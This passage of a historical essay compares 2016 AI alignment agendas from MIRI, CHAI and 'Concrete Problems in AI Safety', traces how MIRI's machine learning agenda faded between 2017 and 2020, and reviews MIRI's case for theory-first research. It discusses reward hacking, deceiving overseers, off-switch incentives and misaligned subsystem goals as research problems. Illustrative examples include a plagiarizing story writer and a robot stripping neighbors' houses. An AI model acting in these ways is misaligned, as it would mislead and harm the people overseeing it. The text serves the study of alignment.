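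The table below rearranges the chart. The last column adds CHAI's early work, which MIRI left out. CHAI had not launched yet.

| MIRI's 2014 agenda | MIRI's machine learning agenda | Concrete Problems | Related CHAI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity identification | = Inductive ambiguity identification | ~ Distributional shift | Inverse reward design |
| Domesticity (having a low impact) | = Impact measures | ~ Side effects | Assistance games, inverse reward design |
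| Realistic world-models | ~ Environmental goals | ~ Reward hacking | Inverse reward design |
| – | Informed oversight | ~ Scalable oversight | Assistance games |
| – | Averting instrumental incentives | – | The off-switch game |
| – | Robust human imitation | – | Assistance games |
| – | Conservative concepts | – | – |
| – | Mild optimization | – | – |
| – | – | Safe exploration | – |
| Decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection | – | – | – |

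MIRI marked two matches with an equals sign, both between its own two agendas. Four of the five problems in "Concrete Problems" have a counterpart in the machine learning agenda. MIRI marked all four of these matches as rough, but some are much closer than others.

Distributional shift is the closest match, since Taylor and colleagues thought the underlying technical challenge was the same and only drew the boundary in a different place. If a robot's training does not settle whether to throw away a cellphone, "Concrete Problems" treats this as scalable oversight, while MIRI's agenda counts it as an ambiguity to identify. Side effects and impact measures are also close, because both involve a penalty for changing the world too much.

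The two oversight problems, scarce feedback and possible deception, differ more. A story-writing system that needs only 100 human ratings has solved the first problem, but it can still plagiarize if the raters don't notice. A report that exposes plagiarism helps with the second problem only if someone has time to read it.

Reward hacking and environmental goals match least closely. Taylor and colleagues traced all reward hacking to goals that designers define through a system's sensors. But in the advertising example from "Concrete Problems", people really do click on the larger advertisements, so the system deceives no sensor. The problem is that clicks are a poor measure of what the company wanted. MIRI's own two agendas also match only loosely here. The 2014 work mostly concerned agents with no clear boundary between themselves and their environment, while the new work concerned how to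 build a model of the world in which a programmer can specify a goal such as a sandwich.

The chart also omits some connections. Taylor and colleagues described corrigibility, a topic in the 2014 agenda, as part of averting instrumental incentives. Amodei and colleagues had a related idea, "variable indifference", for an agent that maximizes its reward without trying to change the reward function or manipulate people. They also suggested training an agent so that an observer can easily infer its goal from its actions, which would serve much the same purpose as informed oversight.

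CHAI's work is harder to fit into the rows because it applies one idea, assistance games, to many problems. Amodei and colleagues listed these games as an approach to side effects, while Taylor and colleagues discussed them under both informed oversight and instrumental incentives.

In the talk that MIRI published, Taylor said that researchers could be more confident when "relatively independent approaches" reached similar conclusions. In at least two of the areas where the programs agreed, their work was not very independent. Taylor and colleagues credited Paul Christiano with a strong influence on informed oversight. Christiano also co-wrote "Concrete Problems", and its discussion of scalable oversight drew heavily on an essay from his blog. In discussing side effects, both papers cited earlier work by Stuart Armstrong.

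### How to choose a problem

According to MIRI, the principle behind agent foundations is to start with the long-term problems that researchers understand least, and the principle behind "Concrete Problems" is to start with those that apply best to present systems. MIRI placed its machine learning agenda between the two and stated no separate principle for it. Taylor and colleagues said they had chosen broader and less explored topics than "Concrete Problems" and had spent more time on entirely new directions.

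Safe exploration shows the difference. Taylor used it in her talk to illustrate the approach of "Concrete Problems", because the problem comes up constantly in current systems, is fairly easy to study, and will probably matter for more capable ones. It was also arguably the most studied of the five problems, and it is the only one with no counterpart in MIRI's machine learning agenda.

MIRI's wording makes "Concrete Problems" sound a little more cautious than it was. Amodei and colleagues found much less prior work on side effects and reward hacking than on the problems of learning, and called their proposals for the first two preliminary. They cared more whether researchers could run experiments on a problem than whether many already had.

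The choice between the principles depends on which mistake would be worse. Researchers may have to redo much of their work on present systems if the least understood problems determine what a solution has to look like. The theory, however, may be of little use if engineers build something the theorists did not anticipate. Nobody in 2016 had strong evidence about which outcome was more likely.

CHAI's researchers started from a flaw they saw in the standard formalism, so neither principle describes their choice well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected a solution to matter for AI's long-term future and to be useful soon in self-driving cars and personal assistants. They compared their problem to one in economics, where an employer has to design incentives for an employee with desires of their own. A robot has no such desires, so they concluded that misalignment in AI comes entirely from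 a difference in information. If people could characterize the correct reward function, they could program it into the robot.

MIRI's problem of environmental goals is a reason to doubt this. In an assistance game, the human and the robot both observe the true state of the world. Taylor and colleagues were concerned with a system that has only its sensors and a world model it learned itself. Even if everyone knows that the person wants a sandwich, the designers still can't say which states of the system's model contain one. Solving this problem could be considered part of characterizing the reward function, but CHAI's first models assumed it was already solved.

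### What counts as progress

The "delusion box" appears in both "Concrete Problems" and MIRI's agenda. Amodei and colleagues proposed simulations that contain one. They noted that earlier research on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical, and thought that experiments might improve its "relevance and clarity". Taylor and colleagues looked for a mathematical condition under which a system would prefer a real sandwich to the illusion of one.

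"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called for statistical assurances about how often a system would fail on unfamiliar data. It also discussed designing learning systems to satisfy a contract, which in software engineering specifies what a component must do. It praised the formal verification of the US federal aircraft collision avoidance system but described such verification as often infeasible for modern machine learning.

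The two groups differed on how strong a guarantee had to be. The speech experiment in "Concrete Problems" required a classifier to be well calibrated, and one that reports 95% confidence and is wrong 5% of the time meets that requirement. Taylor and colleagues would not have accepted such a classifier for a critical system.

CHAI's researchers usually defined a new formal model, proved something about it, and then tested the result on a small case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues followed their proof about expert demonstrations with the navigation experiment, using reward functions built from 3 or 10 map features. Informative demonstrations did better than expert ones in both versions, and on two of the three measures the gap was larger with 3 features. They also predicted that experienced users of robots that learn from demonstrations would try to teach quickly instead of performing the task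 as well as possible.

### Assumptions about future AI, and the intended audience

MIRI's machine learning agenda depended more than the other programs did on a forecast that advanced AI would come soon and descend from the machine learning of 2016. If either assumption was wrong, the agenda would lose much of its advantage over agent foundations, which MIRI considered less dependent on them.

"Concrete Problems" did not depend on such a forecast. Amodei and colleagues discussed reinforcement learning and supervised learning to keep the paper concrete, and they expected similar problems in other kinds of AI. Even if they were wrong about that, the work might still improve existing systems.

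CHAI's first papers did not specify how a future robot would work internally. Their theorems assumed that it could track the probability of every possible reward function and plan accordingly. This made the robot closer to the idealized agents of MIRI's 2014 agenda than to a neural network, although the experiments used simpler approximations.

The programs were also aimed at different readers. Olah called for open work across institutions, and "Concrete Problems" offered machine learning researchers experiments they could run with familiar tools. MIRI hoped its new agenda would attract some of the same people, and Taylor wanted to hire several researchers and start collaborations. CHAI wrote its first papers for robot designers and warned them, for example, that users would not behave as their algorithms assumed. Open Philanthropy also wanted the center to bring more academics into the field.

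These audiences overlapped. Mallah (2017) borrowed heavily from the MIRI agendas and "Concrete Problems" for a map of safety research published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Taylor, Critch, Soares and Christiano gave him feedback on it.

### A robot that builds a house

Taylor and colleagues described a robot that has to build a house for a homeless family and might tear down the neighbors' houses for materials. This case does not appear in the other two programs, but their methods make it fairly clear what a researcher following each one would do next.

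A researcher following "Concrete Problems" would treat the neighbors' houses like the vase, as something the robot might damage while doing its task. She could simulate a building site with finished houses close by and loose planks farther away, and reward the robot only for the new house. She would train one robot with an impact penalty and one without, change the layout in every episode, and count the houses built and damaged. If the penalty worked, she would try it on another task, such as building a bridge. She could begin immediately and would soon know whether the penalty stopped this robot from damaging houses, but not whether it would stop a much more capable one, which might take timber from inside the walls and leave the houses looking intact to whatever measures the damage.

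A researcher on MIRI's machine learning agenda could start from Taylor and colleagues' suggestion to exempt whatever follows from the existence of the new house, then state this rule precisely and look for cases where it fails. For example, it would exempt a flood if the new house blocked a stream. The researcher would then have to change the rule or prove under what conditions it is safe.

He could also use other parts of the agenda. If one in a million of the plans that human builders might choose involves stripping a neighbor's house, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose such a plan with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Under informed oversight, the robot would report where it got each plank. A system that identifies ambiguity would stop and ask about a house that looked abandoned.

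At CHAI, a researcher would make the robot uncertain about how much its client values the neighbors' houses and work out what it could learn from the client's behavior. Suppose the client has always paid $300 for timber when stripping the house next door would have cost $100 in labor. If the client is rational, they must have a reason to leave the house alone that is worth at least $200 to them. If the designer had only an empty lot in mind when writing the reward function, inverse reward design would leave the robot unsure of the value of houses, and a cautious planner would avoid damaging them. The researcher would try to prove that this works in a simple model and then test it on a simulated grid.

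But the neighbors are not players in this game. If the client doesn't care about them, a robot that has learned the client's reward function perfectly may still tear down their houses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned a robot that serves several people with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. An impact penalty would protect the neighbors whether or not the client cares about them. Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a proxy for the real aim, which was to avoid harming the interests of everyone else.

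Someone working on agent foundations would probably set aside the example of the house. Measuring the robot's impact requires comparing what happens if it strips a house with what happens if it does not. A researcher can run both versions in a simulation, but a robot reasoning about its own choice cannot, so it faces the unsolved problem in decision theory from MIRI's 2014 agenda.

### Subject and method

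"Theory-first" can mean studying idealized agents before learning systems, or putting proof before experiment. The four agendas compare as follows:

| Program | Subject | Method | Theory-first in subject? | Theory-first in method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Idealized agents of any design | Definitions and proofs | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI's machine learning agenda | Advanced systems that resemble present machine learning | Definitions and proofs, with a few proposed experiments | No | Mostly |
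| CHAI's early work | A robot that has to learn what a person wants | New formal models, proofs and small simulations | Partly | Partly |
| Concrete Problems | Machine learning systems of 2016 and their near successors | Experiments, mostly in simulated environments | No | No |

The new agenda changed MIRI's research subjects considerably but its methods only a little. In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) wrote that the agenda gave much higher priority that year to specifying the right goals and to making systems tolerate errors in those goals. Other researchers, including Scott Garrabrant, stayed with the older agenda.

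MIRI assigned half its team to learning systems, which it probably would not have done if it had believed that nobody should study them until the theory of idealized agents was complete. The agenda is therefore evidence against a strict version of the doctrine reading, at least regarding the choice of subject. It is consistent with a milder version, in which MIRI considered agent foundations more important but wanted a hedge in case advanced AI came soon.

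The agenda is much weaker evidence about method. Researchers convinced that proof has to come before experiment could have written it, but so could mathematicians doing what they were good at. MIRI researchers' comments on other people's work are more informative. Taylor and colleagues expected alignment to require both theoretical and applied research. MIRI wrote that without a basic formal theory of reasoning and decision-making, alignment would be "a much more difficult task". That is a strong claim for theory, but it does not imply that safety was impossible without it.

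## What happened to MIRI's machine learning agenda, 2016 to 2020

By May 2016, half of MIRI's team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, had committed to spending most of their time on the agenda for at least a year. In MIRI's August strategy update, Nate Soares named Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey as two more people who would work on the agenda's main topics. Carey, a data scientist, was already collaborating on the agenda and was due to join the staff in September.

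Soares expected modest progress and found it hard to say whether such a new program would produce any breakthroughs. He said MIRI had spent much of the first half of 2016 writing up earlier results and coordinating with other groups, and he was looking forward to a few months of uninterrupted research at the end of the year.

### MIRI's ratings of its own progress

Every year, Soares scored progress in MIRI's research areas on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "limited", 3 "modest" and 5 "sizable". MIRI classed most of the machine learning agenda under error tolerance and value specification. The table combines the scores in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) with the 2017 results in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018).

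| Research area | 2016 predicted | 2016 rated | 2017 predicted | 2017 rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Work in both of the agenda's main areas fell short in 2016, and Soares expected only limited progress on either in 2017. Work on Vingean reflection went far better than he had predicted, even though MIRI had given it a lower priority that year.

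These scores are weak evidence about how hard the problems were. MIRI rated itself, and each score reflected only the largest result in an area, so a year of small advances could still earn a 1. Soares based his 2017 forecasts on both the hours MIRI planned to invest and how easy he thought progress would be. A forecast of 1 could therefore mean that the problems looked very hard or that MIRI planned to spend little time on them. Error tolerance had also disappointed him before the agenda existed, scoring 1 in 2015 against a predicted 3. Value specification rose from 1 to 2 in 2016.

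Neither area appears under its old name in MIRI's review of 2017, which came out in November 2018. Scott Garrabrant had taken over the predictions earlier that year and merged most of the work on error tolerance, value specification and Vingean reflection into a category called "robust delegation". The merged category scored 4 for 2017. Its score for each year from 2015 to 2017 equals the highest score among the three older categories, so the 4 came from Vingean reflection and doesn't show that the other two scored 2 and 1.

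In his 2018 plans, Garrabrant reported the results in both the old and new categories, and warned that the new grouping made the 2016 predictions look more accurate than they had been. He also created a category called "other", which would include any progress on the machine learning agenda that had little connection to agent foundations. He predicted a 2 for it in 2018.

### The first months of 2017

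At the end of February 2017, MIRI published Taylor's 2016 conference talk and introduced it as a survey of problems "we're working on". In the April strategy update, MIRI first recalled its priorities from August 2016, including the new agenda, and then reported that senior staff had changed their minds about when AGI might arrive.

On average, MIRI's researchers now thought an early arrival of AGI moderately more likely than they had a year or two before. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, had gone in a few months from losing to the weakest human professionals to beating the best, without any large conceptual advance. AI research was also attracting more money, talent and interest in general intelligence. The researchers did not agree on a date, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

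The new forecast was a reason to favor research that could produce results soon, and it gave more weight to scenarios where AGI shares features with the machine learning of the time. MIRI had designed the machine learning agenda for those scenarios. Judging by the forecast alone, MIRI had a better reason to pursue the agenda in April 2017 than when the agenda began.

By then, however, Taylor was working on a different problem with Garrabrant and a new colleague, Sam Eisenstat. They were studying Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data. Some of these explanations might contain agents with goals of their own, which could distort the predictions. A footnote in the strategy update described this work as a recent priority, most closely related to naturalized induction, one of the topics in agent foundations. Soares did not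 announce that MIRI was reducing its work on the machine learning agenda.

### Taylor's explanation

Taylor gave her reasons in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS stands for "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems"). She posted it on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for alignment researchers, and stressed that she was speaking for herself and not for MIRI or the others involved.

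Bensinger (2017), in *June 2017 Newsletter*, listed the post as new on June 16. Some of the dates in the post are wrong. Taylor listed her other work while leading the agenda in chronological order, but she labeled two entries for January to April as 2016 even though they follow "November-December 2016". She first thought of the agenda around March 2016, so she must have meant 2017. The April strategy update supports this, since it describes the same problem with induction that she listed for January and February.

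According to Taylor, the agenda began with her view that safety researchers should think more about machine learning. At about the same time, some of her colleagues had come to expect AGI sooner. After discussions with Soares and others, she compiled a list of problems and did most of the writing of the paper. The plan was for some of MIRI's researchers to then try to solve the problems.

Progress was slow. With Carey's help, she had developed concrete ideas about how a system could identify ambiguity in its training data, and had written up part of this work in four forum posts. In retrospect the work looked to her like a dead end, although she was not highly confident. She and other researchers had thought about many of the remaining problems, but their understanding had improved only slightly and was still vague.

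Taylor thought the main reason was that the problems were very difficult. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong intuition about how to make progress. The case for a typical problem was that the existing method was flawed and people seemed to do something better. For environmental goals, the flawed method was a reward signal. People seem to have goals about the world itself, which suggests there may be a better method but gives a researcher little idea of where to start.

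She contrasted this with agent foundations. Before September 2016, researchers could already have the intuition that some method would solve many problems of logical uncertainty in the limit of unlimited computing time. Garrabrant and his collaborators then found such a method, logical induction, which assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A strong intuition can be wrong, but Taylor thought a researcher who follows one is at least testing a definite model of the problem. She had come to think that such intuitions were a better guide to choosing research than arguments that a solution was plausible.

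The agenda was also more ambitious than it might seem from its narrow problem statements. Taylor described it as "going for the throat", because it aimed to solve all of alignment for someone who already had powerful reinforcement learning. The hardest parts, such as specifying a goal about the real world, could not be put off. Agent foundations also aimed at the whole problem, but to a lesser extent.

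Her taste was another factor. "Personally, I strongly lean towards preferring theoretical rather than empirical approaches," she wrote, but she left open whether the field as a whole should share this preference. The agenda's problems turned out not to suit purely theoretical work, probably because there was no clear mathematical standard for a solution. For environmental goals, she doubted that anyone could state the problem in a recognizable mathematical form. Good solutions were easier to recognize in agent foundations because it had a clearer standard.

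Finally, Taylor admitted that although she was officially in charge of the agenda, she "mostly did other things" during that time:

- Around September 2016 she worked on logical induction, both the mathematics and the paper.
- In November and December she tried to work out why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed.
- In January and February 2017 she studied the problem with induction.
- From February to April she thought about strategy and about how groups of people come to know things.

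October is the only month missing between September and April. Taylor believed she had mostly been right to do this, because the other work was probably more valuable, but she regretted that it "made the official story somewhat misleading".

Taylor's post is the most detailed account of the episode and is candid about her own part in it, but it is less reliable as a measure of how hard the problems were. She thought the agenda's difficulty was part of why she had found other work more appealing, but the agenda also made little progress while she, its leader, was working on other things. The comparison with agent foundations is uneven because MIRI had been working on those problems since at least 2014 and had made several partial advances before logical induction. Taylor's list also covers only her own time, so it does not show how much LaVictoire and Critch worked on the agenda.

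Some changes in her views went well beyond this agenda. She now thought that essential safety problems, including environmental goals, were hard philosophically as well as mathematically. When she tried to picture a satisfying solution, she could not imagine what a proof of its safety would assume or conclude. She expected researchers would have to change their basic concepts substantially before they could choose the right problems to formalize.

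She had also become wary of working within any fixed agenda. Each one she knew, including agent foundations, "Concrete Problems" and Christiano's program, either contained problems that looked impossible or left out large parts of AI safety. She no longer wanted to choose research on the basis that outsiders would understand it, which had been a significant but secondary argument for the machine learning agenda. She argued that people outside the field were worse at telling good alignment research from bad, so trying to please them would favor worse research. She still thought it slightly better on balance if outsiders could follow the work.

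Taylor still recommended the paper to people new to AI safety, and advised those with a machine learning background to start with its problems, among others. She said she continued to think about how to use machine learning systems safely but was not concentrating on the eight problems.

### The departures

The agenda soon lost most of its team. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that LaVictoire and Taylor had left and named four new full-time researchers, Eisenstat, Marcello Herreshoff, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. It added that research priorities had "shifted somewhat" as a result of these staff changes. At least two of the four were agent foundations researchers, since Soares had assigned Demski and Benson-Tilsen to logical uncertainty, decision theory and related topics the year before.

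The announcement did not mention Critch. In its review of 2017, MIRI (2018) wrote that the researchers on the agenda had moved on to other projects "on good terms", but did not name them or say where they had gone. FHI, the Oxford institute that had helped run the 2016 colloquium, listed Carey as a collaborator on a new project with its researcher Owain Evans.

MIRI budgeted between $2.1 million and $2.5 million for 2017 and spent just under $2.1 million. It attributed the largest deviation from its budget to the departure of the agenda's researchers. It raised about $5.8 million that year, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016. Part of this was the first installment of a three-year Open Philanthropy grant, and about 42% came from donors who gave cryptocurrency.

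MIRI's official explanation was one sentence in its review of 2017, much shorter than Taylor's. The review mentioned a "reduction in our focus" on the agenda and explained that MIRI still considered the problems highly important and regularly returned to them, but had found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other research so far. This agrees with Taylor's view that the problems were very difficult, but leaves out her preference for theory and the time she spent on other topics. The review also reported that MIRI held a workshop on the problems during 2017, so it had not abandoned the agenda completely.

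### How quiet the change was

MIRI had given the agenda a good deal of publicity in 2016, and in August Soares called it the biggest change to MIRI's research plans. Readers had to piece together the reduction from much smaller notices:

- In April 2017, the strategy update mentioned that Taylor was working on a different problem.
- In June, the newsletter linked to her post under the neutral title "Jessica Taylor on the AAMLS Agenda".
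- In July, the newsletter reported that she and LaVictoire had left.
- In December, MIRI (2017) noted in a fundraising post that most of the agenda belonged to the new category of robust delegation, without mentioning any reduction.
- In November 2018, the review of 2017 stated that MIRI had reduced its focus on the agenda.

Newsletter readers who clicked on its links could have read a frank account of the reduction by mid-June 2017, but donors who read only the annual strategy and fundraising posts might not have learned about it until almost a year and a half later. The delay was partly accidental, because MIRI held back the whole review until it could refer to an explanation of its newer research. MIRI apologized for publishing the review so late.

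MIRI was slow to tell readers plainly that a prominent commitment had not worked out as planned, but it did not keep this secret. Its newsletter promoted a post in which the agenda's leader called the official story misleading, which MIRI probably would not have done if it had wanted to hide the problem.

### Unpublished research and engineers

While the machine learning agenda was shrinking, MIRI began a different kind of work. In its April 2017 strategy update, it described some new research directions as "very preliminary and exploratory" and said it would keep this work private until at least late 2017. Staff were unsure whether the results might also help people build more capable AI, which could leave less time for alignment research. They also wanted to be free to think without having to judge the risk of publishing each new idea.

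MIRI wanted programmers for this work as well as mathematicians. In April it was looking for software engineers to build and test safety ideas "related to machine learning". That summer it held trials in which participants trained as research engineers, and it hired one of them. By December it had announced its first engineering hires: Jesse Liptrap, a mathematician who had spent four years on Google's Knowledge Graph, and Nick Tarleton, formerly the lead architect at a search company. MIRI hoped to add about ten research staff, mostly engineers, over the next two years, and expected its budget to reach $3.5 million in 2019.

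Soares described the work at length in MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). The researchers were building software to test their intuitions, and tools for repeating such tests quickly. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and often reasoned about it with type theory, a branch of logic. Part of the appeal was the clear feedback a programmer gets, such as whether the code passes the compiler's checks. MIRI also thought good engineers could now speed up its research, whereas previously it had known how to use only a rather unusual kind of mathematician. In 2018 it hired Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

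The work aimed at what Soares called "deconfusion", learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when someone adds 8 to infinity, but students can now learn coherent concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Soares thought that researchers were still confused in this way about concepts such as "optimization", and that they could not direct a very powerful system precisely until they understood them better. He valued logical induction because it made probabilities about mathematics less mysterious, even though it had no immediate practical use.

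The new work did not grow out of Taylor's agenda. Soares attributed it to ideas that he, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein had developed separately, and said Fallenstein had started about three years earlier, before the machine learning agenda began. He called the new directions "quite contiguous" with agent foundations and warned applicants that anyone bored by logical induction would probably dislike them too. Work on agent foundations also continued, and its largest publication of 2018 was "Embedded Agency", by Garrabrant and Demski. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), "Embedded Agency" presented the older problems as parts of a single difficulty, which is how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is itself part of the world it reasons about.

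By November 2018, MIRI had turned the previous year's temporary privacy into a general policy of keeping most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares explained the reasoning with two examples. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but not faster, and it can't be used to build a more powerful computer. Probability theory, however, helped researchers invent modern machine learning, even though a programmer can now build an image classifier without thinking much about it. MIRI ought to share discoveries like interval arithmetic widely, but publishing ones like probability theory might speed up the development of dangerous systems. Soares thought it very difficult to know in advance which kind a new insight would be.

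He accepted that the policy would have substantial drawbacks, making it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism from other researchers. The policy also makes the record after 2017 harder to interpret. MIRI's yearly scores left out any research that it did not expect to publish soon, so a low score could mean either little progress or just little public progress.

### Whether MIRI aimed to align deep learning or replace it

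The first theme Soares listed in 2018 was a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. MIRI wanted a method that was just as broadly applicable but transparent and easier to align from the start. The other two themes were finding parts of thinking that could be made very transparent and running experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had previously tested on a computer.

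Soares argued that even if researchers made existing systems much more robust, an AGI based on similar principles would still be too opaque to align in practice. MIRI had made a related argument in December 2017. It expected most kinds of AGI to take years to align after someone had built them, so it wanted leading developers to choose designs that were easier to understand from the beginning.

This looks much more like replacing deep learning than aligning it, but Soares hoped to gain an understanding that MIRI could pass on to whoever eventually built AGI, rather than to build a competitor. He said that the new methods did not have to match machine learning in speed or convenience, and that they would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon. In a footnote, he allowed that the easiest way to build an AGI that people could align might be to use descendants of deep learning. If AGI was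 already close, he expected most of the value of MIRI's work to come from applying it directly to systems based on deep learning.

MIRI did not release the technical details, so outsiders cannot tell how it divided its effort among the three themes or how far it got with any of them. Soares's description does show that, although MIRI had moved toward programming and experiments, its engineers were not continuing Taylor's machine learning agenda. Taylor had asked how to make AGI safe if it resembled the machine learning of 2016, while the first and most prominent of the new themes was to find a different way to build AGI.

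### The outcome in 2020

In November 2018, Soares was optimistic about the new directions. He wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research "to die soon" and that some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually yield approaches to all the basic problems of alignment. He also called it "blue sky" research and conceded that the case for it then rested mostly on abstract arguments.

In 2020, MIRI judged that its main research effort had "largely failed", according to Longterm Wiki, which attributes the phrase to MIRI's update that year and cites a MIRI post from 2024. A short, secondhand quotation is poor evidence for why the work failed or whether all of it did. The phrase most likely refers to the research directions that began in 2017, since the machine learning agenda had by then not been a main effort for about three years.

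Consistent with the report, MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. A shortage of money probably did not cause the failure. MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, more than in any other year from 2019 to 2023, and Timelines Wiki records a two-year grant of the same size from Open Philanthropy that year.

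## The case that MIRI put theory first out of conviction

In 2018, Soares wrote that an AGI based on the principles of existing systems would be too opaque to align in practice. He had made a similar argument in the autumn of 2016, while half of MIRI's researchers were officially working on machine learning. The timing supports the view that MIRI put theory first because it believed nobody could reach safety any other way, since Soares could not have invented the argument later to excuse the agenda's failure.

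### A small target

The 2016 version appeared in a post for MIRI's annual fundraiser. Soares distinguished AI designs that are aligned with people's objectives from a larger group that are "alignable", meaning that researchers could still get them to that point. His argument runs as follows:

1. Designs for smarter-than-human AI can differ from one another enormously, and only a small share of them are alignable.
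2. Reasoning and planning will be a large part of what makes a very capable system capable. To use these abilities safely, developers probably need a good model of how the system reasons and how its reasoning serves the intended goal.
3. Without a fairly principled understanding of this kind, developers are unlikely to arrive at an alignable design.
4. Present machine learning techniques do not provide that understanding.
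5. The prospects for aligning advanced AI are therefore poor unless researchers develop approaches that are more principled than present machine learning.

Soares concluded that the most important thing an additional alignment researcher could do was to help make the first generally intelligent systems alignable. MIRI would contribute ideas early, so that developers had better designs to choose from when they built those systems. The work was abstract. For example, one of his benchmarks was for MIRI to have "a fully naturalized AIXI" by 2020. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and in a naturalized version the agent would be part of the world it reasons about.

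If Soares was right, a researcher who trains a neural network to avoid breaking vases may be improving a design that nobody will ever be able to align. But his argument leaves room for approaches other than theory. He wrote that success was "unlikely" without principled understanding, and he allowed in a footnote that turning an alignable design into an aligned one might be just as hard and important. He expected the wider research community to be better suited to that job. In another footnote, he admitted that he had not yet argued that developers need a good model of the system's reasoning, the claim that connects the small target to MIRI's kind of research.

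On this view, the machine learning agenda was insurance against less optimistic scenarios. When a reader asked what MIRI was doing for such scenarios, Soares mentioned some of the questions in Taylor's agenda. Another respondent called the agenda's assumptions about AGI relatively pessimistic, but was "somewhat optimistic" that a good outcome was possible even if they proved right, which a strict believer in theory would not have been.

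### Where a system does its reasoning

In February 2017, MIRI's newsletter linked to an essay by Taylor on the motivations for "highly reliable agent design". MIRI used this term for the core of agent foundations, including decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Taylor's essay supplies much of the argument that Soares left out.

Taylor distinguished top-level reasoning, which uses algorithms that the designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which those algorithms produce and the designers do not understand in the same way. In AlphaGo, the top level includes the search through possible moves and the training method, while the network that proposes moves does subsystem reasoning. Taylor also imagined a program that evolves strategies for video games by combining the most successful ones. The selection rule is simple, but with enough computing power the strategies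 may start to make plans of their own, and these opaque planners will come to dominate the system.

Her argument concerned "consequentialist reasoning", choosing actions by predicting their results, as people do when carrying out plans that take years. It also used the idea of a pivotal act, an action that affects the world enough to end the period of danger from AI.

1. The first AI systems capable of a pivotal act will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
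2. The usual path of AI development will not produce this reasoning at the top level.
3. It will therefore arise in subsystems.
4. Reasoning that arises there will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
5. The usual path therefore leads to powerful systems with the wrong goals, and so to catastrophe.

MIRI hoped to avoid this outcome by discovering a simple core of good reasoning that developers could build into the top level. In a comment on the essay, Soares said his intuition was slightly different. He thought people who understood good reasoning would be better able to make it happen in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes", but he did not think they needed that understanding to build a highly capable system. If they had needed it, he would have been less worried, presumably because nobody could then build dangerous AI without first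 learning to make it transparent.

Taylor described other ways to avoid the danger. People could do the long-range reasoning themselves and use limited AI systems as tools, although this might be much less effective. Paul Christiano was looking for ways to align systems whose reasoning remained opaque. Developers could also hope that the top level would stay in control, as it mostly did in AlphaGo, and concentrate on directing it toward the right goals. Taylor put the problems from "Concrete Problems" and from her own machine learning agenda under this last approach. She reported that MIRI had a strong intuition that this hope would fail, though she herself was "somewhat confused about the details".

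By this account, the machine learning agenda was mainly preparation for a situation that MIRI's leaders did not expect. It still had some use to them, because someone has to specify a system's goals whichever path developers take. But a group with these views would naturally treat it as secondary.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had led to the essay, was most skeptical of the claim that the first systems capable of a pivotal act would need fully general reasoning. AlphaGo reasons about the consequences of moves but does not model consequences in the physical world, and he thought later systems might be similarly limited to certain domains. He was unsure about the random goals. His first intuition was that selection would often push a subsystem's goal toward something reasonable, but he had been surprised by Taylor's example of Solomonoff induction, where agents with their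 own goals may come to control the predictions.

Taylor also conceded that nobody had clearly argued for MIRI's particular topics. A researcher could study good reasoning in other ways, for example by thinking about how to train reinforcement learners that have a model of the world. She attributed the focus on problems like decision theory mostly to intuitions that were hard to put into words. Such intuitions could be a sign of deep conviction, but mathematicians might also describe a taste for certain problems this way.

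### Dewey's assessment and Soares's reply

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of highly reliable agent design in 2017. He reported spending more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it, including time in conversations with MIRI. The detailed versions did not persuade him or seem to capture MIRI's views, so he settled on a simple one. In this version, people who do not know how an AI system should reason and make decisions will make many mistakes in designing one. Even minor mistakes can be catastrophic if the system is so capable that nobody can intervene afterward. Developers should therefore understand what they are doing before they build such a system.

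According to Dewey, at least Soares and Yudkowsky believed that catastrophe was very likely without significant progress on many of these problems. They thought another approach might make the work unnecessary, but they did not know of one. This account is good evidence that MIRI put theory first out of conviction, since Dewey had talked with MIRI's researchers for years and did not share their view.

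He put the chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help researchers build aligned AI at about 20% if they did relatively little other alignment research. Allowing for other research reduced his estimate to about 10%. He gave several reasons:

- He had found no case where anyone used a complete set of axioms to predict or fix problems in a real AI system. AIXI was the closest example, and the most he could say for it was that two accomplished machine learning researchers had found it a useful source of inspiration.
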